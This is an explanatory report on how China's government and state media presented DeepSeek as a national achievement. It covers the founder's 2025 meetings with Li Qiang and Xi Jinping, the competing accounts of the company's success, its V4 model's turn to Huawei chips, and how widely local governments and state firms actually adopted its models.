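# How the Chinese government and state media presented DeepSeek as a national achievement

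## How did China's leaders recognise DeepSeek in early 2025?

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China, builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then among the best American models. That day the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a meeting with China's premier. Four weeks later he sat in the audience while President Xi Jinping addressed the country's leading private entrepreneurs. State media soon presented the company as proof of national strength, and local governments and state-owned firms began to install its models.

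The two meetings are the earliest evidence of how China's leaders regarded DeepSeek. The company's success has two competing explanations. The systemic account attributes it to China's policies, education, markets and political system, which would make DeepSeek one case among many. If it came instead from an unusual founder and team with an unusual source of money, as in the exceptional account, we can infer little from it about China at large.

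### DeepSeek and its founder

Liang grew up in Guangdong, the southern province that led China's market reforms in the 1980s and 1990s. According to a profile in Business Recorder, he entered Zhejiang University, an elite Chinese university, at 17 and completed a master's degree in information and communication engineering in 2010. In 2015 he co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which trades using mathematical models instead of human analysis. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that the fund first used AI-driven strategies in 2016 and switched entirely to AI in 2017. By the end of 2021 its portfolio exceeded 100 billion yuan, or about $14 billion.

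In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would put resources into artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass people at most economically valuable work. DeepSeek followed within a few months. Griessel (2026) recounts in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* that High-Flyer funded it.

Unlike most of the Chinese technology industry, DeepSeek avoided building apps and concentrated on models, which it released as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own computers. Its staff were mainly graduates and doctoral students from China's top universities. Liang rarely spoke in public. In July 2024, six months before he advised the premier, he gave one of his two known interviews to the Chinese outlet Waves. He complained that for thirty years the country's technology industry had cared only about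 making money and had ignored innovation. He thought the industry had enough capital but lacked confidence.

### How to read an official readout

Most of what the public knows about either meeting comes from an official readout, the approved summary that the state news agency Xinhua and the state broadcaster CCTV issue afterwards. Readouts follow a nearly fixed order. Xinhua's Chinese text on Xi's meeting, *习近平在民营企业座谈会上强调* ("Xi Jinping stresses at a symposium on private enterprises"), names Xi first, with all three of his titles. It then lists the other members of the Communist Party's top committee who took part, and six business leaders with their full company positions. A long paraphrase of Xi's speech follows, and then the names of five lower-ranking officials. A single line at the end mentions the remaining entrepreneurs without naming them. Whether a founder is named as a speaker or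 only shown in the television footage is a deliberate choice.

Official accounts rarely report what each guest said. The readout of the January meeting attributes one collective statement to all nine speakers, that the past year's achievements were hard-won. The English versions give even less detail. Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025) names none of the speakers, and the first English notice of the February meeting, Xinhua's *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025), lists four leaders and no entrepreneurs. A person's absence from the English text is therefore not evidence of a snub.

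### The premier's symposium of 20 January 2025

Each March, China's premier delivers the Government Work Report, which covers the past year's results and the coming year's plans, to the national legislature. In January he invites a small group to comment on the draft. Trivium China's *Premier solicits input into Government Work Report* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang held the 2025 meeting on the afternoon of 20 January and was due to deliver the report on 5 March. Government departments and regions also received the draft for comment. The meeting was not called to discuss AI policy, and AI does not appear in the readout.

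CCTV named nine speakers, listing Liang Wenfeng fourth, after Zhang Hui, Ren Shaobo and Liu Jun and before Wei Hongxing, Chen Xuedong, Chen Hongyan, Du Bin and Zou Jingyuan. It gave no affiliations, but newsletters did, and the lists in Geopolitechs and in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025) mostly agree. Ren was the party secretary of Zhejiang University, where Liang had studied. Liu came from the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Wei from robotics and Du from a leading Beijing hospital. Chen Hongyan worked on the preservation of ancient books, and Zou was an Olympic gymnast. The lists disagree about Zhang Hui, identified as a Bank of China director in Geopolitechs and as the dean of economics at Peking University in ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk's version is more likely, since the group already had a banker and the corresponding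 list for 2026 also opens with economists, but no official text confirms either.

Liang was the only speaker from a company that builds large language models. He looked out of place in the CCTV footage, and one Chinese reporter quoted by ChinaTalk thought a viewer might take him for a student representative.

Liang's invitation to Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, cannot have been a response to global fame, which DeepSeek did not yet have. Geopolitechs reported that DeepSeek released R1 around noon and that Liang then left for the compound. Technology shares fell worldwide a week later, on 27 January, after DeepSeek's models had shaken the belief that the future of AI lay in expensive proprietary systems. The invitation can hardly have been a response to R1's reception either, because the model had been public for only a few hours. Business Recorder, in a profile published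 after the shares fell, took the invitation as a sign that Beijing recognised DeepSeek's potential to upend the global AI order. That interpretation credits the officials who drew up the guest list with knowledge that nobody had at the time.

Officials more likely invited Liang because they knew DeepSeek's reputation inside China. The industry had nicknamed it "the Pinduoduo of AI", after a discount shopping platform, because its models were so cheap to use. Liang's team had also introduced two design changes that reduced the computation and memory a model needs. One of them runs only part of the model at a time. Officials may also have heard that a new release was close, though the readout includes no reason for inviting any of the guests.

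DeepSeek was also not the first AI company to get such a seat. The readout printed in Science and Technology Daily (2024) listed Li Yanhong, known abroad as Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, second among the speakers at the same meeting a year earlier. Baidu had announced China's first rival to ChatGPT in March 2023. In January 2019 the guests of the previous premier, Li Keqiang, included Chen Tianshi of the AI chip designer Cambricon, according to China's State Council (2019). In 2025 the seat went to a different kind of person. Robin Li ran one of the country's biggest internet firms and had said in 2023 that China would never recreate OpenAI's success and should concentrate on applications, while Liang ran a young laboratory that took the opposite approach.

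According to the readout, Li Qiang told the guests that China had comprehensive strengths in its institutions, market, industry and talent. This closely resembles the systemic account in the later argument over credit, but Li was talking about the economy as a whole, and the readout does not connect the remark to Liang or his company.

### Xi Jinping's symposium of 17 February 2025

By mid-February DeepSeek was famous. The next meeting had a much larger subject, however, which was the standing of private business in China.

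That standing had suffered since 2020. In November of that year, officials halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, largely withdrew from public view. The government then imposed strict new rules on internet platforms and private tutoring companies and enforced antitrust law more aggressively. According to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, these measures made markets anxious and the private sector less vigorous. Most of the campaign had ended well before 2025, but business confidence had not recovered, consumer spending was weak and the United States had just imposed new tariffs.

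Xi had previously used a symposium to reassure entrepreneurs on 1 November 2018, during an earlier trade conflict and amid open talk that private firms should make way for state ones. He told them they were "our own people". According to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years*, the 2025 meeting was the first high-level symposium on the private economy since then. Xi had also met business leaders in July 2020, but that group included state-owned companies and foreign investors.

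RIETI counts 31 invited entrepreneurs. Many came from semiconductors, AI, new energy and robotics. Food producers and a cybersecurity company also attended, which RIETI connects with the government's concern for national security. Property developers, whose industry was in a deep slump, were absent. Five guests were born after 1980, and five led companies in Hangzhou. Zhang Jun, an economist at China Galaxy Securities, told Yicai that the share of technology founders was higher than in 2018.

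Six of the guests spoke: Ren Zhengfei of the telecoms company Huawei, Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD, Liu Yonghao of the agricultural group New Hope, Yu Renrong of Will Semiconductor, Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree and Lei Jun of the electronics company Xiaomi. Liang did not speak, and Xinhua did not name him. Yuyuantantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster, confirmed that he attended, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported, and video of the event also showed him. *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025) describes how Chinese commentators studied the pictures and drew seating charts from them.

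Liang became far more famous between January and February, but his official role shrank from named speaker before the premier to unnamed listener before the president. This was probably not a demotion. Jack Ma and Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, also sat through the meeting in silence, and most of the six speakers led large manufacturers with years of results. The exception was the head of Unitree, a start-up that, like DeepSeek, was one of what the Chinese press had begun to call the six little dragons of Hangzhou. The organisers could easily have made DeepSeek the centre of the event, but they chose not to.

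Xi spoke mainly about policy. He said that the party's basic line on private business "cannot change, and will not change", and that the sector's difficulties were local, temporary and solvable. He promised fair access to markets and finance, payment of overdue bills, and an end to arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures of property. But he added that firms that broke the law would be investigated, whoever owned them, and that entrepreneurs should love their country and help others to prosper.

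Xi also listed the strengths private firms could draw on: fast progress in education and science, a large and skilled workforce, complete industrial supply chains, a market of more than 1.4 billion people and the advantages of China's political system. This is again the systemic account in general form. But in the same speech he said that a company's own inner drive comes first in its development, which supporters of the exceptional account could quote just as easily. Neither AI nor DeepSeek appears in the readout.

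### The same seat a year later

The premier's next consultation on the Government Work Report, on 19 January 2026, helps show how special Liang's invitation had been. The meeting also covered the draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's programme for 2026 to 2030. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier* names nine speakers, as many as in 2025, and the list looks much like the earlier one. It included two finance experts, the head of a state-owned company, a university president, a hospital director, a choreographer, a badminton champion and, again, the founder of a language-model company. This time the founder was Yan Junjie of MiniMax, a four-year-old firm with 385 employees that had listed its shares in Hong Kong ten days earlier.

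In Yicai's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, the reporter Zhang called Yan only the second representative of an AI company to attend one of Li Qiang's symposiums, after Liang. Baidu had attended in 2024, however, so the count is right only if it is limited to firms founded to build AI models. In April 2026 Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, joined another of Li's symposiums, on the state of the economy. By then senior leaders had met almost every major Chinese developer of AI models, according to Trivium China's *Li Qiang invites Moonshot AI to econ symposium* (2026).

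The sequence suggests that Liang attended as that year's representative of a rising industry, and that officials saw several companies as fit to represent it. This is only weak evidence that they treated DeepSeek as one product among others, because guests from other fields also rotate. A choreographer replaced a librarian and a badminton player replaced a gymnast, but the latter change doesn't show what the premier thinks about the sources of excellence in gymnastics.

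### What an invitation can and cannot show

The two meetings show at least that someone in the central government thought DeepSeek mattered before the rest of the world did, and that a month later the leadership wanted its founder at a meeting with the heads of the country's best-known companies. RIETI goes further, saying Liang's attendance in February demonstrated that the government had made AI a core part of its national strategy. That may well be true, but Liang was one of 31 guests and did not speak, so his attendance is weak evidence for it.

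The February meeting was also a signal to other businesses. The evidence for this is stronger, because the meeting's declared purpose was reassurance and the guest list fitted it. Jack Ma's return signalled to investors that the campaign against technology firms was over. Analysts thought the government was acting out of need as well as goodwill. "The government has no choice but to support them if it wants to compete", Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics said of private companies, in a report carried by Shepparton News.

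An invitation to meet China's leaders gives no lasting protection. Jack Ma advised the premier on the draft Government Work Report in January 2019, at the same meeting as Cambricon's founder, but Ant's listing collapsed less than two years later. ChinaTalk warned in January 2025 that attention from top leaders might bring DeepSeek investment and government contracts, but also closer scrutiny and demands such as a "golden share", a small state holding that carries special rights over a company's decisions.

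A seat at these meetings does not show that the state had directed or paid for DeepSeek's work. Baidu, Alibaba and New Hope, all private businesses, had seats too. High-Flyer was still funding DeepSeek when Liang met Li and Xi. DeepSeek completed its first round of outside financing only in mid-2026, with a national AI fund among the investors (Guiji Guancha Pro, 2026).

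## How did officials and state media explain DeepSeek's success?

Neither readout of Liang's meetings with the leadership gave a reason for DeepSeek's success. Explanations came over the next few weeks from a spokesman for the legislature, from scholars whom state newspapers interviewed, and from commentaries on the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper. Most offered some form of the systemic account, but they made several separate claims, some much bolder than others.

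### One of a group of companies

At a press conference on 4 March 2025, the day before the national legislature's annual session opened, a reporter asked the session's spokesman, Lou Qinjian, about foreign reactions to Chinese AI, which ranged from admiration to worries about national security. Lou answered that DeepSeek represented the rise of a group of Chinese AI companies. *DeepSeek's success proves China's innovative, open, sharing approach* (Fan, 2025) reports that he also said their teams were mostly young and middle-aged people, who were becoming the backbone of the country's science and technology.

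Lou presented DeepSeek as typical of its industry, but that does not show whether the state helped the industry, hindered it or made no difference. In his published remarks, he credited no particular policy and did not mention Liang.

*DeepSeek's progress shows China tech's inclusiveness* (2025), from the *People's Daily* tabloid *Global Times*, also includes Lou's comparison with mobile phones, which he used to discuss openness. He said Symbian, once the dominant operating system, declined because it was closed, while Android and Arm gained ground through open collaboration. Arm is an odd example, since it licenses its chip designs for a fee. Lou then objected to governments that politicise technology in the name of national security. He was mainly trying to reassure foreigners about a Chinese product, rather than explain where it had come from.

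### Policy, data centres and universities

A bolder explanation had appeared in mid-February, when the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* interviewed Yao Xu, an associate professor at the Fudan Development Institute in Shanghai. Yao gave two reasons for China's breakthroughs in AI in *How China Propels Global AI Innovation* (2025). One was technical work like DeepSeek's, in which local teams got high performance from limited computing power and shared the results. The other was an "innovation ecosystem" of forward-looking policy, data resources, cooperation between universities and industry, and new infrastructure. The infrastructure included East Data West Computing, a national programme that puts data centres in western China to serve demand in the east.

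The point about local teams would fit quite well with the explanation that DeepSeek was exceptional. The point about the ecosystem is a strong form of the systemic explanation because it names causes. But the institute's English summary of the interview includes no evidence that DeepSeek used anything from that ecosystem, such as a data centre, a dataset or a grant.

Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences gave the Global Times a similar list in March: policy support, many possible applications and lively private companies. Premier Li Qiang had said much the same about the whole economy on 20 January, before DeepSeek's success. The explanation may still be right, but the timing suggests that people did not arrive at it by studying DeepSeek.

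### Export controls and open release

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and state media presented DeepSeek as evidence that the restrictions did not work. *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025), a profile of Liang published on 27 January 2025 by the state broadcaster's international channel, CGTN, reported that online commenters had criticised the restrictions as "counterproductive". On 18 February a commentary on People's Daily Online claimed that Chinese companies had shown they could break through "high walls", a reference to the American policy of strictly guarding a few vital technologies, known as "small yard, high fence". On 7 March the paper's Italian edition added that such walls could not stop innovative thinking.

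Emma Lupano, who studies Chinese media at the University of Cagliari, quotes both articles. She points out in *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (2025) that commentators also applied the phrase to OpenAI and other American companies that keep their models closed. A government's export ban is quite different from a company's decision about what to publish, but by merging them, the commentators could answer both with the example of DeepSeek, which had worked around the ban and then given the result away.

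Liang himself was less positive about the controls. In interviews before R1, he said his company's real challenge had never been money but the ban on high-end chips. 陈 (2026) quotes the remark in *DeepSeek造芯进展曝出！梁文锋3年前或已战略布局* ("DeepSeek's chip-making progress revealed").

DeepSeek's open release of its models was the easiest achievement to celebrate, because anyone could check it. Lou called it a contribution of "Chinese wisdom" to the world. Liu Shangxi, a member of the legislature's advisory body, told the Global Times that DeepSeek was essentially about "technological equality", because its low cost helped smaller companies. The People's Daily Online commentary of 18 February described the papers and products of DeepSeek and its neighbours in Hangzhou as public goods that could benefit every country. Lupano observes that commentators treated the company's business decision to publish its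 models as a display of the nation's attitude.

### A study of two editions of the *People's Daily*

Because single quotations cannot show how common a message was, Lupano collected articles containing the word "DeepSeek" from the Chinese and Italian editions of the newspaper's website over about two months in early 2025. The Chinese edition yielded 27 commentaries totaling about 65,000 characters, which she estimates to be 30,000 words or more. The Italian edition, founded in 2021, yielded 15 articles totaling about 5,200 words.

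Lupano used keyness analysis to decide which terms to examine closely. This method compares how often a term occurs in the texts under study with how often it occurs in a large reference collection, in this case a sample of Chinese web pages from 2017. If a phrase makes up one in every thousand words of the commentaries but one in every million words of ordinary Chinese, it is a thousand times more frequent than expected and ranks near the top. A word like "and" scores low because it is common in both. She used the ranking only to find passages, which she then interpreted herself.

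The top term in the Chinese commentaries was "Chinese-style modernisation", the Party's name for its development programme, followed closely by terms for the private economy. Some commentaries discussed Xi's February symposium and urged private companies to serve national goals and share their wealth. The commentaries gave DeepSeek itself little space and usually grouped it among the six little dragons of Hangzhou, with the robot makers Unitree and Deep Robotics, the video game studio Game Science, the brain-computer interface company BrainCo and the design software company Manycore. One commentary described the companies' young staff debugging models on the subway and sketching diagrams at breakfast stalls. Only one article, from 6 February, discussed DeepSeek's technology and its talented employees at length.

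Liang appeared briefly or not at all in the coverage. Lupano argues that this turned one company's achievement into an achievement of the whole people and of the system that had empowered them. To show that the Party took the credit in the end, she quotes an 18 March commentary that said the Party had mastered the "key" to an innovative China.

The Italian edition also said little about Liang, but it was more dramatic. It reported that DeepSeek had shaken the "invincibility" of the American technology industry, and it treated Nvidia's decision to offer DeepSeek's models on its platform as strategic recognition. The Chinese commentaries avoided confrontational language. They called China a "major country" and reserved "strong country", or powerhouse, for a goal it had yet to reach. Lupano concludes from this that official media take a more measured tone at home than abroad. She found that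 both editions presented China as a member of the developing world and also as its benefactor.

### How much the study can support

Lupano's finding about tone is the weakest. Her Chinese collection contains only commentary, while the Italian one includes news reports because she found too few opinion pieces in Italian. One of her examples of dramatic Italian, "sharp decline", described share prices on 27 January and might have appeared in any news report that day. Only two journalists regularly sign articles in the Italian edition, so some of the difference in tone may reflect their habits. The keyness ranking could not support the finding either, because her only reference collection was Chinese and she read the Italian texts for themes she had already found in the Chinese ones.

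The ranking also has a problem on the Chinese side, because it compares the articles with ordinary web pages from 2017. Almost any *People's Daily* commentary from 2025 would look unusually full of Party phrases next to those. Comparing the articles on DeepSeek with the paper's other commentaries from the same weeks would have been a better test. Lupano's search also caught articles about private business that mentioned DeepSeek only in passing, and these unsurprisingly said little about its founder. Her only evidence that the Party took the credit is one sentence that doesn't mention DeepSeek.

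The evidence for the grouping of DeepSeek with other companies is stronger, because the quoted passages are explicit and Lou made the same point two weeks after the 18 February commentary. Lupano leaves the question of whether readers believed any of it to research on audiences.

A simpler possible explanation for Liang's absence is that he avoided attention. Jack Ma's troubles in 2020, which began after he criticised the country's banking system, had given Chinese founders good reason to keep quiet. But this can't fully explain Liang's absence, because Zhao wrote a long profile from his old interviews, and writers at the *People's Daily* could have done the same.

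CGTN's profile also shows that state media did not have a single message, at least in the first week. CGTN published it for foreign readers one week after its parent had shown Liang advising the premier. Liang's quoted remarks read almost like a case for the exceptional account. He said innovation needs as little intervention and management as possible and usually arises by itself. He thought China undervalued its best people because it had too little "hardcore innovation" for them to show their ability. He also thought many Chinese chips had failed to develop because they lacked a supporting technical community.

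### DeepSeek-V4 and the turn to Chinese chips

State media praised DeepSeek in 2025 for needing few chips, and a year later for using Chinese ones. On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next generation of open-weight models. V4 could handle a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, up from 128,000, but CGTN's headline emphasized the chips: *DeepSeek unveils new AI model adapted for Huawei chips* (2026). Huawei, whose Ascend processors compete with Nvidia's, announced that its full range of Ascend systems could run V4.

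DeepSeek prepared the model with Huawei and Cambricon and gave Nvidia and AMD no early access. This reversed the industry's usual practice, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'*.

AI companies use chips to train models and then to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Training is much harder for a chip to support, and the V4 launch was mostly about inference. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, presented V4 as a shift away from reliance on the American company. "Symbolic" was a fair description. Cheng also reported that DeepSeek had tested its method of spreading the model across many chips on both Nvidia's and Huawei's hardware, so it had added Huawei as a supplier without dropping Nvidia.

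Huawei's newest chips were scarce as well. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned it could serve V4 only at limited capacity until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship the new machines in quantity. Training on Chinese chips came more slowly. In June, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with it. By July, 陈 reports, Huawei was saying that Ascend chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training.

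Yuyuantantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, gave a flattering explanation for the long wait for V4. It argued that DeepSeek had given up rapid releases to spend months reworking its software for Ascend chips. The post quoted analysts who saw a self-contained Chinese AI industry taking shape, though gaps in performance remained. The post most likely appeared on Sunday 26 April. One reprint of Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026) is dated 25 May, but Bloomberg wrote that the preview had come out "a few days ago".

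The newsletter ChinaTalk saw the same work as a burden. Its *DeepSeek V4* says DeepSeek had become China's "national champion" in language models and was therefore expected, more than any other laboratory, to prove that Chinese chips worked. Competitors used smuggled chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad. ChinaTalk also blames the loss of staff and of DeepSeek's lead at home on Liang, who built no large consumer business after R1. On this view, official favour was one reason the company slowed down. Both sides accept that the Chinese chips delayed DeepSeek, but they disagree about whether that was worth celebrating.

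On 26 April, China Daily's editorial *Openness, cooperation serve AI development* (2026) presented V4 as a triumph of both openness and self-reliance. It placed the model just behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in mathematics, science and coding. It credited China's AI industry with a complete industrial chain, a huge market and a deep pool of talent, the same strengths listed in early 2025, but acknowledged that "bottleneck" problems remained in some fields. The consultancy Trivium China, in *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026), thought V4 was clearly behind the leading American models and not obviously ahead of its best Chinese rivals, but counted its closer fit with Chinese chips as progress. That progress probably suited state media because it gave them a success to report when the model's ranking was disappointing.

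### The dispute over the "Sputnik moment"

In January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen described DeepSeek as AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The Next Web was still using the label when DeepSeek's V4 came out. For Chinese officials the comparison was a mixed compliment, because it put China level with the United States but also presented DeepSeek as the start of a race between enemies.

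*Beyond Sputnik* (2026), published by People's Daily Online on 13 July, rejects the comparison between DeepSeek and Sputnik. It argues that the satellite came out of a military contest in which each bloc kept its technology to itself, whereas DeepSeek made its model available to everyone. It says Western analysts miss this difference because they interpret every non-Western advance in Cold War terms. The article prefers the term "DeepSeek Moment" and traces the company's openness to thousands of years of Chinese civilisation, with its ideals of harmony and shared benefit. Much of the rest consists of statements by Xi on international cooperation, and those with dates are from 2022 and 2023, before DeepSeek was known outside the industry.

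This is the broadest version of the systemic account, and it explains very little, because Chinese companies that keep their models closed share the same civilisation, and Meta, an American company, released open-weight models before R1. It does not mention Liang. Its argument for peaceful technology begins awkwardly, with a list of Chinese breakthroughs that includes hypersonic systems. In January 2025, the Italian edition of the *People's Daily* had also welcomed the blow to American "invincibility", which is close to what people mean by a Sputnik moment.

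### From one company to a supply chain

By the end of 2026 DeepSeek had become one example among several in the official story of Chinese chips. On 1 December it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models to customers. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article for the Global Times, Chu (2026) quoted a commentator who described the release as a complete loop of Chinese models, Chinese computing power and real users. DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes closer cooperation with Huawei to come, but DeepSeek may not want to depend on Huawei permanently. According to a Reuters report relayed by 陈, it has been designing its own inference chip to reduce its reliance on both Nvidia and Huawei.

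Five days after DeepInfer's release, the Global Times published its plainest version of the systemic account. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) cited experts who said future competition would depend less on any single model or company than on how well the whole ecosystem worked together. The article offered more support for this than Lou had in March 2025, describing a China Telecom model trained entirely on 8,192 Huawei chips and similar work at the technology companies ByteDance and Meituan. But it opened with Yan Junjie of MiniMax, who had taken Liang's place at the premier's symposium in January. Yan gave his company's new model 50 points out of 100 and said a shortage of computing power had been the main constraint in building it.

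## How far did local governments and state firms adopt DeepSeek?

The state's part in spreading DeepSeek's models is much easier to document than any part it had in creating them. Within about six weeks of R1's release, dozens of local governments and many of the largest state-owned companies announced that they had adopted it. State media presented the announcements as a sign of how quickly China was adopting AI. Some of these governments and companies had a working service, but others had only installed the model or had little more than a plan.

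### Why installation was quick

Before R1, the best language models were either foreign or closed, which made them risky or expensive for Chinese state bodies, according to Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025). *DeepSeek R1 来了，点亮数据中心行业新机遇* ("DeepSeek R1 is here", 2025), by 标普信评, the Chinese arm of the rating agency S&P, drew the same contrast. It counted Alibaba's Qwen among the mainly closed models, although Alibaba had published open-weight versions of Qwen since 2023. R1 was the first model that was Chinese, free to download, and about as good as the best American models.

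State bodies mostly chose private deployment, running a downloaded model on their own servers or cloud to keep their data inside the organisation. 天翼云 (Tianyi Cloud), the cloud business of state-owned China Telecom, describes how it did this for China Construction Technology Group, a large company owned by the central government. Soon after the Spring Festival holiday, Tianyi's engineers showed the group R1 running on their cloud. They advised it on which processors to use and how to build an interface, then set up the processors, storage and fast connections to the group's other computers. After installing the model, they tuned it so that more people could use it at once, and the group gave its staff an AI assistant that ran on it. The account is an advertisement and has no figures on use, but it shows that the process depended little on DeepSeek itself.

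The full R1 has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek released them in a format that uses one byte for each, so they take up about 671 gigabytes and the model needs several AI chips working together. DeepSeek also published "distilled" versions, which are much smaller models trained on R1's answers. An office that installed one of these could say it had deployed DeepSeek, which is probably why many Chinese announcements specify the "full-blooded" version.

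Few offices had to buy their own machines to run R1. Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and the three state telecoms operators offered it on their clouds within weeks, as 标普信评 reported, and many cities already had a government cloud. Shenzhen made R1 available to every city agency on its government cloud on 16 February, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025).

### Guiyang, from installation to use

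Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province in the south-west, was among the early cities to adopt DeepSeek. On 13 February a state-owned developer in the adjoining Gui'an New Area finished installing and testing DeepSeek's models. Guiyang Daily (2025) reported that the developer ran them alongside models it already had from Huawei and the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

A month later the city held a news conference on its plans. Its operations centre had connected DeepSeek to official documents and more than 1,000 data tables for a question-answering system. Such systems usually search the documents for relevant passages and pass them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. When local rules change, officials can update the documents without retraining the model.

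The city also planned to connect DeepSeek to 12345, the hotline for complaints and non-urgent questions in Chinese cities. Software would turn each call into text, draft a work order and send it to the responsible department. Guiyang Municipal People's Government's *Guiyang and Gui'an governance enter AI era* (2025) describes the hotline connection in the future tense and the question-answering system as still under construction. Later that month, Thome's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (2025) listed a chatbot and a smart hotline as the focus of Guiyang's "initial deployment", which readers could easily take to mean that both were running. The city described only one system as complete, a medical emergency system that suggests first aid to people waiting for help and reminds doctors which equipment to bring.

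Guizhou put DeepSeek into public use in early April, when it opened an AI assistant that ran on a local copy of the model at a service centre in Guiyang's Nanming district. China Daily (2025) reported that a resident named Yang asked it how to claim a refund on her medical insurance card and understood the procedure and paperwork within two minutes. This is a useful service, but the example covers only one person on launch day, with staff there to guide her.

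Liaoning, a north-eastern province, moved faster with its hotline. Global Times' *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China* (2025) reported on 19 February that the hotline had integrated DeepSeek. The system was expected to make organising data 20 times as efficient as doing it manually, but nobody had yet measured this. In March the provincial newspaper claimed that complaints were reaching the right departments more efficiently. iLiaoning's *Liaoning's 12345 Hotline System Integrates DeepSeek* (2025) shows that the province was still promoting the system in September. It is unclear whether callers got better help. In February 2026 People's Daily named hotlines as early adopters of AI but said the service behind them still needed work. It gave three main measures of a hotline: the shares of calls that get through, problems that staff resolve and callers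 who are satisfied. Comparing those rates before and after the installation would be the obvious way to test whether the service improved.

### How many adopted it

The most widely cited count of local governments using DeepSeek comes from Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank. Thome, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that Zhiding found 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March 2025. That was roughly a fifth of the total, since mainland China has 31 provincial governments and more than 300 at the level below. "Fully deployed" was a generous description, because the 72 included Beijing, which had begun only on 4 March, six days before Zhiding published, with an app that advised businesses on registration and forms.

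李, 阮 and 吴 reported a higher figure than Zhiding's, more than 100 government units, in *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策* ("Problems and solutions in applying DeepSeek to government services"). They called their count incomplete, and a "unit" may be a single department, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

*SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* (Li, 2025) lists six state-owned energy and chemical groups that had completed private deployments by 26 February: Sinopec, PetroChina, China National Offshore Oil Corporation (CNOOC), Sinochem, CHN Energy and China Southern Power Grid. The three state telecoms operators had adopted DeepSeek first, though they were selling access to it as well as using it. According to Asia Times, Xinhua counted at least 20 central state-owned enterprises adopting DeepSeek.

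Xinhua's figure is safer than a much larger one, 45% of central state-owned enterprises by 21 February, which is weakly sourced. *How China's State‑Owned Giants Are Accelerating AI with DeepSeek*, a blog post by Data Thinking Notes, credits the 45% figure to the consultancy iFenxi but does not explain how iFenxi counted. There are about a hundred such enterprises, so 45% would be more than twice Xinhua's minimum. Two of the dozen companies the post names are subsidiaries of one group, China Railway. If iFenxi counted a whole group whenever one subsidiary installed the model, it could easily have reached 45%.

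All of these are counts of installations at best. Shenzhen Government Online reported that the city's Longgang district had provided "intelligent support for over 20,000 civil servants" in early February, but that is the number who could use the model, and many may never have opened it. Futian, another Shenzhen district, released efficiency figures, which appear in Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China's Cities Roll Out 'AI Public Servants'*, but the district was measuring its own project.

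### What the tools did

DeepSeek did mostly clerical work. Foshan, in Guangdong, used it to help fill in forms and planned to have it search records on urban management and the environment. Police in Nanchang used it to find the laws that applied to a family's housing dispute, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek*. Gao Zeng, an official in Futian district's digital services bureau, told China Daily that each of the district's "AI employees" had a named human supervisor who was responsible for everything the tool did.

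The state companies had larger ambitions. Sinopec planned to use DeepSeek for seismic data processing, oil reservoir development, chemical research and customer service. CNOOC made it available to its internal management software and online purchasing site. Trivium China doubted that many state firms could move so quickly from basic digital systems to effective AI, and expected the benefits to go to those that already had strong digital teams.

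Some claims went beyond what R1 could do. Three weeks after R1's release, Ningbo Zhoushan Port reported using DeepSeek to recognise cargo, vehicles and customs seals at its gates. R1 handles only text, so other software must have read the camera images. Thome's examples from Shenzhen include a weather-forecasting model that the city's meteorological bureau was developing with Huawei, but DeepSeek's contribution to it is unclear. Adding DeepSeek's name to an existing project was probably an easy way to get attention that month.

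State media gave such projects a lot of attention. The Global Times took its examples from a state news agency, a local newspaper and a provincial government website, so a city's description of its own project could become national news within days. A second Global Times article four days later, *Local governments, hospitals in China embrace DeepSeek* (2025), added examples of hospitals using the model for preliminary diagnosis.

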